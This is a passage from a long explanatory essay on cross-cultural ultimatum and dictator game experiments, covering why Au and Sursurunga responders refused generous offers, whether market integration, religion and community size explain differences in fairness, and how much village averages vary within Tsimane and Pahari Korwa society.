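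If the spread of offers was about the same in both projects, chance would usually produce a difference in offers of less than five points for the Tsimane and less than eight for the Hadza and the Au. The ten-point fall among the Tsimane is well outside that range, while the seven-point fall among the Hadza is just inside it. The one-point change among the Au suggests that their offers were stable, but with 30 offers in each project, a real change of several points could have gone unnoticed.

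The Tsimane result most likely reflects a difference between villages. The second project sampled only two, and Ensminger and Henrich report that its offers were lower than those from three Tsimane villages in earlier experiments but in line with those from two others. The Hadza average also depends on camp size. In the first project, Henrich and colleagues found an average of 40% in one big camp and 27% in small camps, which the table combines as 33%. The later average of 26% nearly matches the figure for small camps.

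Average dictator game gifts fell from 32% to 26% among the Tsimane but rose from 20% to 26% among the Hadza, so these results do not show a general decline in generosity.

Henrich counts four places where the second project replicated the earlier ultimatum game results. The fourth is the United States, where adults in rural Missouri offered 48% on average, the same as the Los Angeles graduate students. That match is encouraging, but it compares two very different groups of Americans rather than the same community at two times. Among the Tsimane, the second project replicated the overall pattern of low offers and very few refusals, but not the average offer.

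The three groups studied in both projects kept the same order, with the Au well above the Tsimane and the Hadza. However, the gap between the Tsimane and the Hadza shrank from four points to one, which is far too small to rank them. If societies were ranked by average offer, the order in the middle would therefore be mostly noise.

If 25 offers are collected in each of two societies and the standard deviation in both is 15 points, which is typical of the second project, chance alone will often separate the averages by five points and occasionally by more than eight. Samples of this size are large enough to distinguish the Machiguenga from the Los Angeles students, but not from the Mapuche, whose average was eight points from theirs. Henrich and Smith ran two statistical tests on the Machiguenga and Mapuche offers, and neither showed a difference at the usual 5% level. The averages for the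 Kazakh and Torguud herders of Mongolia are even less certain, because each group had only ten pairs.

This arithmetic is also valid only if the players are a random sample of the whole society, and they were at best a random sample of one or a few villages. Recruiting another 30 people in Camisea would give a more precise average for Camisea. A researcher would have to visit more villages to learn how the Machiguenga in general divide money.

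## Why some people refuse generous offers

The Au of Papua New Guinea refused some offers of more than half the stake. A responder who turns down seven coins out of ten gives up seven and costs the proposer three. Neither wanting money nor wanting to punish a greedy proposer can explain that choice.

### Anguganak and Bogasip

In *Market integration, reciprocity and fairness in rural Papua New Guinea*, Tracer ran the ultimatum game in two villages in June and July 1998 to test whether contact with markets and Western life affects how people bargain. The villages are close together and culturally similar, but people speak Au in Anguganak and Gnau in Bogasip, and speakers of one language cannot understand the other.

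Gnau proposers offered 38% on average, compared with 43% among the Au. Gnau responders refused ten of 25 offers, and Au responders refused eight of 30. Only four of the 18 refused offers were for 20% or less. According to Henrich and colleagues, both groups refused offers above half about as often as offers below it. Proposers therefore couldn't reduce the risk of refusal by offering more, and the researchers couldn't estimate an income-maximizing offer for either village.

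These responders were answering a real offer rather than marking a list of possible offers. The stake was 1.4 days' wages, so anyone who refused more than half of it gave up more than 0.7 of a day's wages.

### Gifts and debts

Henrich and colleagues suggest a parallel with gift-giving in these villages and throughout Melanesia, the island group that includes New Guinea. A man who accepts a large, unrequested gift of meat from his neighbour owes a return gift. Until he repays it he ranks below the giver, and unpaid debts add up. The giver can also demand repayment at a bad time or in an awkward form, such as support in a political alliance. Refusing the meat avoids these obligations, and people in these societies often refuse very large gifts. Someone who grew up with this custom may react the same way to an offer of seven coins out of ten. The custom might also explain the large offers,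 since people there seek status by giving.

Fear of debt or lost rank explains refusals in the village better than it explains them in the game. Players are anonymous and play once, so the proposer can never collect the debt, and the responder cannot lose rank to someone who doesn't know who they are. The explanation works only if people carry the habit into a situation where the original reason for it is missing. Tracer did not interview players after the game, so there is no record of what they were thinking. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a textbook unit, mentions both social debt and a dislike of very unequal outcomes, then describes the responders as inequality averse. The refusals cannot establish inequality aversion, because either motive would produce them.

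The second project included the Sursurunga, from the island of New Ireland, to see whether Tracer's result would recur elsewhere in Papua New Guinea, and it did. Barr and colleagues report that a third of the 30 Sursurunga proposers offered more than half, by far the largest share in any of the 15 populations. Eight of 29 responders refused an equal split, and many refused higher offers.

In interviews reported in *Economic Experimental Game Results from the Sursurunga of New Ireland*, Bolyanatz asked responders how they would have felt if the proposer had offered them all ten coins. Of the ten answers quoted, eight express pity or concern for the other player, five mention shame or embarrassment, and none mentions a debt.

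Bolyanatz thinks these feelings come from a strong norm of equal exchange. When Sursurunga repay a gift of pork at a feast, they cut a palm rib to the size of the original piece and use it to measure out an equal one. They consider a smaller piece stingy, and they say a larger one makes the other person uncomfortable. Results from the dictator game give this interpretation some support. Of 15 dictators who said the game resembled something in customary life, 13 gave between four and six coins, compared with six of the 13 who saw no resemblance. But Bolyanatz asked the question after the game, when players might have been looking for a respectable reason for what they had done.

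The Sursurunga also use generosity to coerce people. Bolyanatz describes a woman who was feuding with her mother-in-law in 1998. The mother-in-law invited the whole village to a feast called a gomgom. If the woman came and ate, she would have to make peace, and if she stayed away, everyone would see that she preferred the feud. Bolyanatz argues that some responders refused high offers because they associated them with this kind of pressure. But a gomgom works because everyone knows who is giving and why, so an anonymous proposer cannot apply the same pressure.

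Ten of the 30 proposers offered more than half in the ultimatum game. That is hard to reconcile with Bolyanatz's other suggestion, that such offers were rare because proposers had no wish to act aggressively towards a stranger. One dictator who gave six coins explained that "you have to give more than others", which sounds like competition for status. However, only five of these 30 people gave more than half in the dictator game, and competition for status doesn't explain why the number doubled once the other player could refuse. Some proposers may have guessed, correctly, that an equal split risked being refused.

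### Upper limits outside New Guinea

If Melanesian gift customs were the main cause, people elsewhere should rarely refuse high offers. The strategy method makes this easy to check, because it records the highest offer each responder would accept, or their upper limit. The average upper limit was below 100% in nine of the 14 populations with data:

| Population | Average dictator gift | Ultimatum offers above half | Average upper limit |
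|---|---|---|---|
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 41% | 33% | 83% |
| Accra, Ghana | 42% | 7% | 88% |
| Sanquianga, coastal Colombia | 47% | 7% | 88% |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 41% | 13% | 93% |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 35% | 6% | 95% |
| Samburu, Kenya | 40% | 10% | 97% |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 35% | 5% | 98% |
| Isanga, Tanzania | 36% | 0% | 98% |
| Dolgan and Nganasan, Siberia | 37% | 7% | 98% |
| Hadza, Tsimane, Gusii, Maragoli and American students | 26% to 35% | 0% to 11% | 100% |

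The averages of 98% are weak evidence that a group refuses generous offers. The Shuar average could result from just one responder out of 20 having an upper limit of half. An average of 88%, however, requires at least seven people out of 30 to have a limit below 100%, if nobody's limit is below half. Wage workers in Accra and people in Colombian fishing villages had lower average limits than the Au. They may have their own customs about large gifts, but nobody has shown that such customs affected their answers.

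### Inequality, confusion and reputation

Barr and colleagues explain most of the pattern by a dislike of inequality in either direction. People who dislike it enough will refuse a very lopsided split whichever player it favours, and they will also give generously as dictators. As this predicts, the highest offers people would accept were lower in populations where dictators gave more (significant at the 1% level). The same dislike should also make people refuse low offers, but the lowest offers people would accept showed no apparent relationship with dictator gifts.

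An offer of nine coins and an offer of one both leave a gap of eight, but refusing one coin costs the responder less. The theory therefore predicts that someone who refuses nine coins because of the gap will also refuse one, unless being eight coins ahead bothers them at least nine times as much as being eight behind. A responder who accepts every low offer but refuses high ones probably has some other motive.

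Pity for the proposer is an unlikely reason to refuse a generous offer. A responder who refuses eight coins out of ten also deprives the proposer of the other two, so a responder who felt sorry for the proposer would do better to accept.

Some responders may have been confused. Two of the eight Sursurunga who refused an equal split gave inconsistent answers, and one of them said soon afterwards that he had misunderstood. But Bolyanatz found that the eight had not needed significantly more practice examples than other responders. Confusion should also lead to some refusals in every population, yet in five of the populations every responder would have accepted the whole stake. A confusing list of offers also cannot explain the refusals in Anguganak and Bogasip, where there was no list.

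Other players may have wanted to look tough. Four of the eight Sursurunga, all close relatives, would accept nothing less than all ten coins and explained that they wanted "all or nothing". Barr and colleagues say that neighbours knew the four as difficult people who might retaliate with sorcery if crossed, and suggest that they used the game to strengthen this reputation. The game was anonymous, which makes this explanation less likely, but the four were free to boast afterwards, and a proposer who had offered half and received nothing could have confirmed their story. Bolyanatz had known them for two decades and was not surprised by their demands. Judging by their interviews, two of them may also have had a simpler reason, as they thought that demanding everything would earn them the most money.

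These four would have accepted all ten coins, so each has an upper limit of 100%, and the low Sursurunga average must come from other people. Two more of the eight would have accepted anything from six coins up. The other two gave inconsistent answers, but even if both had upper limits of zero, leaving them out would raise the average only from 83% to about 89%. So in this village sample, the people who refused half were mostly not the people who refused more than half. Similarly, five of 31 Hadza responders refused an equal split, but all of them would have accepted the whole stake.

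### Russia and China

In *Confusion or Fairness in the Field?*, Bahry and Wilson used the strategy method in Tatarstan and Sakha, two republics of Russia, asking responders to accept or refuse each offer on a list. *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers* (Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang, 2004) reports that 56% of these responders refused both low and high offers, although only 7% of proposers offered more than half. In both republics, about half of the responders would have refused the whole stake. Bahry and Wilson conclude that people there hold to a very strong norm of an equal split or nothing. Their evidence favours this norm over confusion about the list, which could explain the refusals but not why nearly all proposers offered half. But they had to infer motives from people's decisions and social backgrounds.

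Some people in western Europe also refused high offers. The survey by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues includes a Dutch study in which 41% of 355 responders refused some high offers, and a German newspaper experiment in which 9% of 1,035 readers refused both low and high ones. A gap this large between neighbouring countries may come more from how the researchers recruited and questioned people than from national norms.

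Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues recorded people's reasons while they were deciding. Students at Sichuan University in Chengdu played in groups, usually of three, with 20 tokens to divide. Each responder group had 15 minutes in front of a video camera to agree on an answer to every possible offer. Nineteen of the 36 responder groups refused at least one offer above half, and two coders independently classified the reasons they gave. A group could give several:

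| Reason | Groups, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Social concern, such as fairness to both sides | 11 |
| The group's own decision rules | 10 |
| Such a high offer is unlikely | 8 |
| Emotional or moral reasons, such as a bad conscience | 3 |
| Unlucky or unpleasant numbers | 2 |
| Marking the wrong box | 1 |
| Avoiding a debt | 0 |

The zero in the last row is the best available evidence that the gift-debt explanation doesn't apply generally. Large gifts create strong obligations in China too, and the researchers expected students to say so. The closest reason students gave was a suspicion that a very high offer must be a trick. Students might still have acted on a habit they didn't put into words, and their reasons don't show what Au villagers were thinking.

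Fairness was the most common reason, but the coders defined social concern broadly. It included remarks that nobody would propose a split so bad for either side, which is a prediction about the offer and not an objection to it. Nor does the concern look like sympathy for the proposers. In two of the three versions of the game, proposers received eight tokens after a refusal, so refusing any offer above 12 left them better off. Sympathetic responders had a much better reason to refuse in those versions, yet only five of the 12 groups that refused high offers in them mentioned social concern, compared with six of seven in the ordinary game. (These numbers are small, and the difference was not statistically significant.)

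The discussions also show that neither dislike of inequality nor confusion fully explains the refusals. Some groups accepted every offer up to a limit and refused everything above it, a pattern that dislike of inequality has trouble explaining. Seven of the 19 groups refused offers with no clear pattern, and these tended to be the groups that reinterpreted the rules or made up their own. One group decided its answers by playing rock, paper, scissors.

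The students might have refused high offers to avoid looking greedy in front of the camera or each other. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with people who decided alone and unobserved, and 38 of 89 responders, or 43%, still refused some offers above half. (The paper gives the figure as 47%, which doesn't match its own count.)

A more serious problem is that eight of the Chinese groups said they didn't expect a high offer, so it would have seemed to them that refusing one on the list would lose them no money. Real offers are a stricter test because refusing one does lose money. In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, described in the Chinese study's survey, about 13 responders received an offer above half, and only one refused. Among the Aché of Paraguay, 16% of proposers offered more than half, and nobody refused. The lists suggest that many people in many countries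 object to a split that favours them too much, at least when they expect to lose little by objecting. The Au and the Gnau often refused such offers even when the money was real, and a local custom about gifts may still be part of the reason.

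## Market integration, religion and community size as explanations

Average offers range from 25% of the stake in one society to 57% in another. A custom about gifts may explain the refusals in two New Guinea villages, but it can't explain this range. The best-known general explanation is that people learn to treat strangers fairly where they often trade with them. Henrich's research teams tested this idea in a 2005 analysis of the first field project and a 2010 analysis of the second.

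### Why fairness and markets might spread together

A stranger selling a goat has less reason to be honest than a relative or neighbour, because the buyer and seller may never meet again and nobody they both know will hear about it if the goat turns out to be sick. People who expect to be cheated will take costly precautions or not trade at all. If everyone in the area shares a norm of dealing fairly with strangers, more trades succeed and each one costs less to arrange. Henrich argues that such norms spread together with markets, because societies that had them prospered through trade, and other societies then copied them or were conquered by them.

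According to a rival theory, people evolved to cooperate with relatives and long-term partners, and in large modern societies they mistakenly treat strangers the same way. Henrich objects that this theory does not explain why offers vary so much between societies or why they rise with the amount people trade.

Henrich makes a similar argument about world religions such as Christianity and Islam. Regular shared rituals and the threat of hell may encourage fair dealing beyond the local group, which would have helped large societies grow.

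Community size should affect punishment. In a village of 50, everyone soon hears who cheated and can stop helping that person. Gossip works less well in a town of 5,000, so fairness there depends on many people being willing to punish a cheat even when they lose something by it. Responders in larger communities should therefore refuse low offers more often.

In an essay for Evonomics, Henrich writes that the games measure "market norms" for brief cash dealings, rather than generosity to family or loyalty to friends. On this view, a Machiguenga proposer who offers a stranger 15% may be putting family first and could be very generous at home.

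### Ranking the societies

In the first project, the researchers had no common measure of how much each group traded, so they ranked the groups by discussion. Henrich and colleagues report that the field researchers stood in a line, and each compared the group they had studied with those studied by the people on either side. They swapped places until nobody needed to move. They made one ranking for market integration, meaning how often people buy and sell, and another for payoffs to cooperation, meaning how far people's livelihood depends on working with others outside the immediate family. The Lamalera whale hunters ranked highest on payoffs to cooperation because whaling needs large crews of unrelated people. The Machiguenga, Tsimane and Quichua ranked lowest.

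Groups that traded more also had more complex political systems (a correlation of 0.91) and larger settlements (0.73). The researchers therefore averaged the groups' rankings on all three measures into a single index, aggregate market integration. The index cannot show whether trade itself matters or something else about larger, more organized societies does. Payoffs to cooperation were almost uncorrelated with market integration.

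The fitted equation, with offers as a percentage of the stake, was:

average offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × aggregate market integration

In the ranks listed by Henrich and colleagues, Lamalera scores 7 on payoffs to cooperation and 9 on market integration, so the equation predicts an average offer of 26.1 + 14.7 + 10.8 = 51.6%. The actual average was 57%. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, which gives a prediction of 33.6%, but their actual average was 26%. The equation accounts for 18 points of the 31-point difference between the two groups. Almost 13 of those 18 points come from payoffs to cooperation, and the rest come from market integration.

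Together the two rankings explained 47% of the variance in average offers between groups. But group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so the rankings explained less than 6% of that variation (47% of 12%). They predict a society's average offer much better than they predict what any one person will offer.

The rankings were also subjective. Henrich knew the results of the games when he ranked political complexity. Allen Johnson, an outside expert who did not know the results, produced a ranking that correlated 0.9 with Henrich's and explained about as much of the variation. This check covered one of the three parts of the market index, but not the ranking of payoffs to cooperation, which had the larger estimated effect. The 2010 analysis left out payoffs to cooperation.

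### Counting bought calories

In the second project, the researchers replaced the market ranking with a measurement. They estimated how much of each household's food energy came from the market, rather than from its own farming, hunting or fishing, and averaged the results for each community. These are the figures for 12 of the 15 populations:

| Population | Calories bought | Following a world religion | Average dictator gift |
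|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 1% | 100% | 41% |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 7% | 100% | 26% |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 21% | 100% | 35% |
| Shuar, Ecuador | 22% | 76% | 35% |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 24% | 100% | 41% |
| Maragoli, Kenya | 43% | 100% | 35% |
| Dolgan and Nganasan, Siberia | 63% | 59% | 37% |
| Samburu, Kenya | 69% | 66% | 40% |
| Isanga, Tanzania | 70% | 99% | 36% |
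| Sanquianga, Colombia | 82% | 84% | 47% |
| Accra, Ghana | 100% | 97% | 42% |

Across all 15 populations, the correlation between the share of calories people bought and the average dictator gift was 0.72, so market integration accounted for 52% of the variance in those averages. Fear of refusal can't explain this relationship, because recipients in the dictator game can't refuse.

Henrich then analyzed individual decisions, adjusting for religion, community size, age, sex, education, income, wealth and household size. Each additional percentage point of calories bought was associated with giving 0.17 percentage points more of the stake in the dictator game and offering 0.098 points more in the ultimatum game. At these rates, a community that buys 70% of its calories would give 8.5 points more (50 × 0.17) in the dictator game than one that buys 20%, for example 43.5% of the stake instead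 of 35%, and would offer 4.9 points more in the ultimatum game. The standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 5 to 12 points for the dictator game difference and 1.5 to 8 points for the ultimatum game difference.

The ultimatum result is also less secure. Some Tsimane players heard the instructions late in the day and went home overnight before playing, and another Tsimane session directly followed a Sunday church service. When Henrich left the Tsimane out, the ultimatum result was no longer significant (p = 0.13). Henrich replies that talking overnight or going to church should raise offers, if anything, while Tsimane offers were low and similar to those in earlier experiments. That is a good reason to keep the Tsimane in the analysis, but the result still depends heavily on one population.

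The Au are the clearest exception to the theory. They buy almost none of their food, but their dictators gave nearly as much as workers in Accra, who buy all of theirs. The Sursurunga also gave more than their market integration would suggest. By adding a second New Guinea population, the team had knowingly made its own hypothesis harder to confirm. This is how the fit changes when one of the two groups is left out:

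| Populations included | Correlation with dictator gifts | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Without the Sursurunga | 0.76 | 58% |
| Without the Au | 0.84 | 71% |

Henrich leaves out one of the two New Guinea populations because having two among 15 gives the region too much weight. That is reasonable, but it is no more a reason to drop the Au than to drop the Sursurunga. A general theory of fairness should also apply in Melanesia, so the figure for all 15 populations is the fairest test.

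The calorie measure may also understate how much the Au deal with markets, because they sell crops there but don't get their food there. They live five hours' walk from the nearest market, but they use about half their farmland for cash crops and do some paid work.

Results from rich countries are harder to reconcile with the theory. University students live in societies where people buy nearly everything, yet they typically give 20 to 30% in the dictator game, about as much as the Hadza. *Social preferences across different populations* notes that Engel's analysis of dictator experiments suggests people give more in less developed societies. Age may be part of the explanation, since Henrich writes in Evonomics that people do not reach adult levels of fairness in these games until their mid-twenties. Engel also pooled experiments that used different methods, and a country's development differs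 from a village's dependence on trade. But the only rich country in the second project was the United States, represented in the dictator game by 15 people from one community in Missouri. The project is therefore much better evidence about communities ranging from foragers to small-town wage workers than about whole countries that live by trade.

### Why the religion result is fragile

In the 2010 analysis, followers of Islam or Christianity offered 10.4 points more in the ultimatum game than other people with the same market integration and other measured characteristics. In the dictator game they gave 6.4 points more, though this difference was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. In the third-party punishment game, the difference was less than half a point.

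Together, the market and religion estimates predict large increases for a community that goes from buying none of its food to buying all of it, and from a local religion to a world religion. Dictator gifts would rise by about 23 points (17 from market integration and 6 from religion) and ultimatum offers by about 20 (10 from each). These increases are roughly as large as the whole range of averages in the second project. Because about half of the predicted rise in ultimatum offers comes from religion, the reliability of the religion estimate matters.

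The estimated effect of religion is not very reliable, because 89% of the people in the study followed a world religion. The Hadza were the only population in which nobody did. If the percentages in the table above also hold for the dictators, nearly half of the dictators without a world religion were Hadza. The Hadza are also nomadic foragers who live in tiny camps and buy no food, so the analysis has little evidence for separating the effect of their religion from the effects of the rest of their way of life.

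When Henrich adjusted for the continent where people lived, the effect of religion on offers disappeared. Analyzing the African populations alone gave broadly the same results as the main analysis, but Henrich describes any conclusion about religion as tentative. The classification of religion is also uncertain. Henrich's team grouped people who reported no religion with followers of local religions, because after years of missionary activity many people use "religion" to mean Christianity.

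### Community size and refusals

Henrich used minimum acceptable offers to test the prediction about punishment, again adjusting for the other characteristics. In a community of 50 people, the most common predicted threshold is zero, and in a community of 5,000 it is half the stake. Onlookers in the third-party game show the same shift. The logarithm of community size predicted thresholds better than size itself, so growth from 50 people to 100 matters about as much as growth from 2,500 to 5,000. The theory predicts this because the first few hundred extra people do the most to weaken a system that depends on everyone knowing everyone's reputation. Henrich also cites ethnographic evidence that communities without effective punishment tend to split up at around 300 people.

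Average thresholds in six of the populations show both the pattern and its exceptions:

| Population | Average community size | Average minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 43 | 25% |
| Yasawa | 109 | 6% |
| Au | 309 | 20% |
| Tsimane | 314 | 7% |
| Maragoli | 3,843 | 30% |
| Gusii | 4,063 | 38% |

The Hadza live in the smallest communities but refused low offers more readily than the Au or the Tsimane, although the theory predicts less punishment in smaller communities. As onlookers they rarely paid to punish, which fits the theory better. The onlooker result may be the more relevant test, because the theory is about people who enforce a rule for everyone.

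The evidence from large communities comes from only two peoples, the Gusii and the Maragoli, who are related. They are the only populations in the top half of the community-size range, since no other population in the analysis averaged above 2,000. If both inherited a habit of refusing low offers that arose for other reasons, it would look like an effect of community size. Henrich found that the effect remained after adjusting for continent, but that adjustment compares the Gusii and Maragoli with other Africans and would not account for a habit that only these two peoples share.

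Market integration is linked to larger offers, but not to a greater readiness to refuse small ones. When Henrich controlled for community size, people who bought more of their food were willing to accept lower offers in the ultimatum game. This relationship disappeared when he left community size out of the analysis.

### Few societies, some of them related

A correlation based on 15 populations is imprecise. Henrich gives a 95% range of 0.4 to 1.0 for the correlation of 0.72, which runs from a modest relationship to a perfect one. Analyzing hundreds of individual offers improves precision less than their number suggests, because everyone in a community has the same market integration score. The 336 dictators in the main analysis came from at most 30 communities.

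The best reply is that the second project tested a relationship the researchers had already proposed, and found it again with a different measure, a stricter procedure and ten new populations. The researchers also couldn't have chosen the populations to fit the result, because they had no calorie figures until the fieldwork was under way. They chose them mostly based on which experienced anthropologists were available. However, five of the 15 populations had also been in the first project, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

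Neighbouring societies may also resemble each other because of shared history rather than shared economic conditions, in which case they should not count as separate pieces of evidence. Seven of the 15 populations were African. The market result held when Henrich adjusted for continent, and it also held under a method that allows for similarity between people from the same place. The religion result did not hold after adjusting for continent, although continent is a crude measure of shared history.

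### People who trade more than their neighbours

In the first project, Henrich and colleagues looked at whether the people who traded most offered more than their neighbours, and mostly did not find this. Such a difference would be expected if trading teaches people to be fair.

People who worked for wages made no larger ultimatum offers than others among the Tsimane, Aché, Gnau, Au, Machiguenga or Mapuche. The Orma of Kenya were the one clear exception. Machiguenga farmers with more land in cash crops offered more, but the result was only marginally significant, and there was no such relationship among the Au or the Gnau. Au farmers with more land in crops for their own use also offered more, contrary to the theory that market integration raises offers. Tsimane offers seemed to vary with Spanish fluency until the researchers adjusted for factors such as village, age and schooling. Living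 closer to a market made no significant difference among the Tsimane, the Au or the Gnau.

Some of these samples were too small to detect a moderate effect, with only 21 Machiguenga, 25 Gnau and 30 Au proposers. But the Tsimane and Aché samples were larger, at 70 and 51, and the results show no consistent direction.

Henrich argues that members of a community share norms. In a village where people expect strangers to split money equally, someone who works only in their garden learns the same rule as a neighbour who works in town. The effect of markets should then appear in comparisons between communities, not within them. The 2010 analysis therefore omitted the standard statistical adjustment that removes all differences between communities. Henrich also reports that bought calories predict offers when measured for each household, but without that adjustment the household figures still largely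 reflect differences between communities.

This answer is coherent and would explain the null results. It is less convincing as an account of how people play, because offers in most groups vary far more than they do among the Gusii. A shared norm may shift the average offer even if most people don't follow it closely.

### Testing cause and effect

Henrich and colleagues state in the 2005 paper that they could not determine the direction of causality. Trade might make people fairer, or markets might grow where people already deal fairly with strangers. Schools, missions or governments might also encourage both trade and fairness. Later researchers have looked for situations that separate these possibilities, but they measured honesty, trust or cooperation rather than ultimatum or dictator offers.

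Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, compared people within the same villages in Greenland, where some residents earn their living in the market economy and others still depend largely on hunting, fishing and personal exchange. Their experiment gave 543 people in 13 villages a chance to break a rule for money. Players privately rolled a die and reported the number, earning more for higher reports, as the economist Alex Tabarrok explains in a quotation in the Danish blog post *Apropos Grønland…* (Punditokraterne, 2022). Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but honest reports of an ordinary die should average 3.5, so a much higher average shows that some players are lying. In some versions, a lower report benefited another person.

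Market participants behaved more honestly than people outside the market economy when the other person was anonymous. They also treated everyone alike, while people outside the market economy were more honest towards their own villagers than towards others. This is close to Henrich's claim that market norms concern strangers rather than friends. It fits less well with the claim that such norms belong to whole communities, because here they differed between neighbours. The comparison can't fully rule out that people who already had these values went into market work, although the difference remained after the researchers controlled for childhood background and other factors.

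The spread of railroads in the United States gives better evidence about the direction of causation. A working paper by Max Posch and Itzchak Tzachi Raz, whose abstract is reprinted in Kevin Lewis's research digest (Lewis 2025, *Crossing Culture*), covers the years from 1850 to 1920. As railroads and population growth gave counties better access to markets, people there became more tolerant, trusted others in general more, and cooperated less through family ties. Migrants to counties with more trade adapted quickly, which suggests that living there changed them. The study did not use economic games, so it supports the general theory but does not show that offers would have risen.

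The most detailed causal test comes from Ethiopia. Rustagi (2024), in *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules*, studied Arsi Oromo herders in the Bale Mountains, whose homeland had no trading centres before about 1900. Emperor Menelik conquered the area and built military camps on easily defended ground. Soldiers and their families began trading there, and after Menelik's death the camps became ordinary markets. Some settlements were therefore close to a market because of military strategy, not because their people were unusually trustworthy or keen to trade. Families rarely moved between settlements, partly because they believed their ancestral land protected them. Rustagi compared members of the same clan who used the same market but lived at different distances from it, from one to five hours' walk.

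The experiment was a two-player public goods game. Each player received six birr and could put any number of them into a common pot, which Rustagi increased by half and divided equally. If both players put in everything, each finished with nine birr. If one put in everything and the other nothing, the contributor finished with 4.5 and the other with 10.5. Players also decided in advance how much they would contribute for each amount the other might put in. Rustagi used these answers to measure conditional cooperation, or how closely a player's contribution followed the partner's. A score of one meant that it rose whenever the partner's did, and a score of zero usually meant that the player contributed nothing whatever the partner did.

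The average score among 720 players was 0.50, and it fell by 0.18 for each additional 1.1 hours' walk from the market. People in more distant settlements also spent six fewer hours a month guarding their shared forest (the average was 28), and their rules banned grazing there for a shorter part of the year.

Rustagi attributes the effect to the difficulty of judging livestock. A buyer can't easily tell whether a cow is healthy, and may be unable to find the seller again at a market with thousands of visitors. Herders in remote settlements mostly trade with people they know, so reputation is enough to keep them honest. Two further comparisons support this explanation. Living near markets for goods that are easier to inspect had no effect on cooperation. At the two-day livestock markets, people who came more often on the livestock day cooperated more, but those who came more often on the day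 for goods such as boots, honey and firewood did not.

This is strong evidence that one kind of market made people more cooperative, but contributing when a partner contributes is different from giving money to someone who can do nothing in return. The livestock explanation also raises a problem for the measure used in 2010, the share of calories a community buys. A family can buy all its flour and sugar without having to trust a stranger, because the quality of both is easy to check. If Rustagi is right about why markets matter, the 2010 measure is only a rough guide to how much a community's people practise fair dealing.

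## Differences between villages and individuals in the same society

The market explanation is based on one figure for bought calories and one average gift per society. If a fairness norm belongs to a whole people, those who share a language and way of life should divide money in much the same way whichever village they live in. Several researchers have tested this by running the same game in many villages of a single people, and found that village averages can differ as much as the averages of whole societies.

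### Twenty-one villages in central India

The Pahari Korwa of central India still depend partly on hunting and gathering, and forests or hills separate their villages. Lamba and Mace (2013) ran the ultimatum game in 21 of these villages for *The evolution of fairness*. According to Hune-Brown's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness*, 340 people each played once for 100 rupees, about two days' pay. The most common offer overall was half, but some villages offered around 30% and others as much as 70%. Responders refused only five offers and accepted some as low as 5%.

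Lamba and Mace reasoned that if a whole people shared a norm, its villages would make similar offers, because people conform to what others do, and responders would demand more where proposers offered more. They found neither pattern, and concluded that ideas about a fair division can vary within a people that shares a language.

The second test is much weaker than the first. The 340 players made 170 pairs, and responders refused only five offers, or about 3%. With so few refusals across 21 villages, nobody could tell whether responders in one village demanded more than responders in another. The strategy method would have let every responder show the lowest offer they would accept. The result does show that proposers who offered half could have offered less with little risk of refusal, whatever they believed at the time.

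The first test depends on how far apart the villages would have been by chance.

### How far chance spreads village averages

Suppose that 20 villages follow exactly the same norm, that individual offers have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and that 20 proposers play in each village. The average offer in each village then has a standard error of 16 ÷ √20, or about 3.6 points. The highest and lowest of 20 such averages typically lie about 3.7 standard errors apart, which is 13 points. A researcher who compares the highest village with the lowest could therefore find average offers of 47% and 34% even though both villages follow the same norm.

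The Pahari Korwa samples were smaller, with only about eight proposers per village. With the same standard deviation, chance alone would spread 21 village averages over about 21 percentage points. The reported range is about 40 points, so the villages probably did differ, but by less than the range implies. If 30% and 70% are the villages' most common offers rather than their averages, chance could explain more of the gap, because the most common of eight offers is very unstable.

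### Nine Tsimane villages

*Culture sometimes matters* (Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter, 2008) reports a study of the Tsimane of Bolivia designed to deal with this problem. The researchers ran a dictator game with 211 pairs in nine villages, all within several hours' travel of the market town of San Borja. Each village had 20 to 25 dictators. The stake was 20 bolivianos, a little less than a day's wage. The researchers showed films to the people waiting, which kept them from discussing the game.

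The researchers also asked recipients what most dictators in the village would give, with a small payment for a correct answer, and what a dictator ought to give. The second question used a Tsimane word for appropriate behavior because the language has no word for "fair".

| Village | Average gift | Recipients' average guess | Average gift recipients thought appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem | 28% | 33% | 32% |
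| Tacuaral | 35% | 23% | 21% |
| Campo Bello | 36% | 23% | 43% |
| San Antonio | 38% | 36% | 35% |
| Jamanchi | 39% | 27% | not asked |
| San Miguel | 43% | 32% | 32% |
| Cedral | 47% | 38% | 46% |
| La Cruz | 50% | 32% | 33% |
| Chacal | 51% | 38% | 63% |

The 23-point gap between Jerusalem and Chacal is slightly wider than the gap between the least and most generous of the 15 populations in the second project. It is also about twice the gap that chance would usually produce. The standard errors imply that gifts within a village had a standard deviation of about 18 points, so chance alone would spread the averages of nine samples of this size over roughly 11 points. In a formal test, differences among villages as large as those observed would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

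Differences in who lived in each village did not fully explain the differences between villages. Village alone explained 10% of the variation in gifts, while age, sex, marital status, schooling, knowledge of Spanish, crop sales, visits to town and need for cash explained 7% without it. Village and these characteristics together explained only 13%.

Distance from San Borja and village size did not predict how much people gave. People in villages that dealt often with loggers gave about seven points less. But the researchers tried several village characteristics after seeing the results, and with nine villages, one of those characteristics could easily have correlated with giving by chance.

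Distance from town also did not explain the Tsimane ultimatum offers in the first project, which Gurven (2004) reported village by village in *Economic Games Among the Amazonian Tsimane*. Those offers came from five other villages. Two were within half a day's walk or a few hours' bus ride of the town of San Borja, and the other three were up to six days away by canoe. People in the nearer villages visited the town seven times as often and did eight times as much wage work outside the village. They offered 36% on average, compared with 39% in the distant villages. The highest and lowest village averages, 42% and 29%, both came from the nearer villages.

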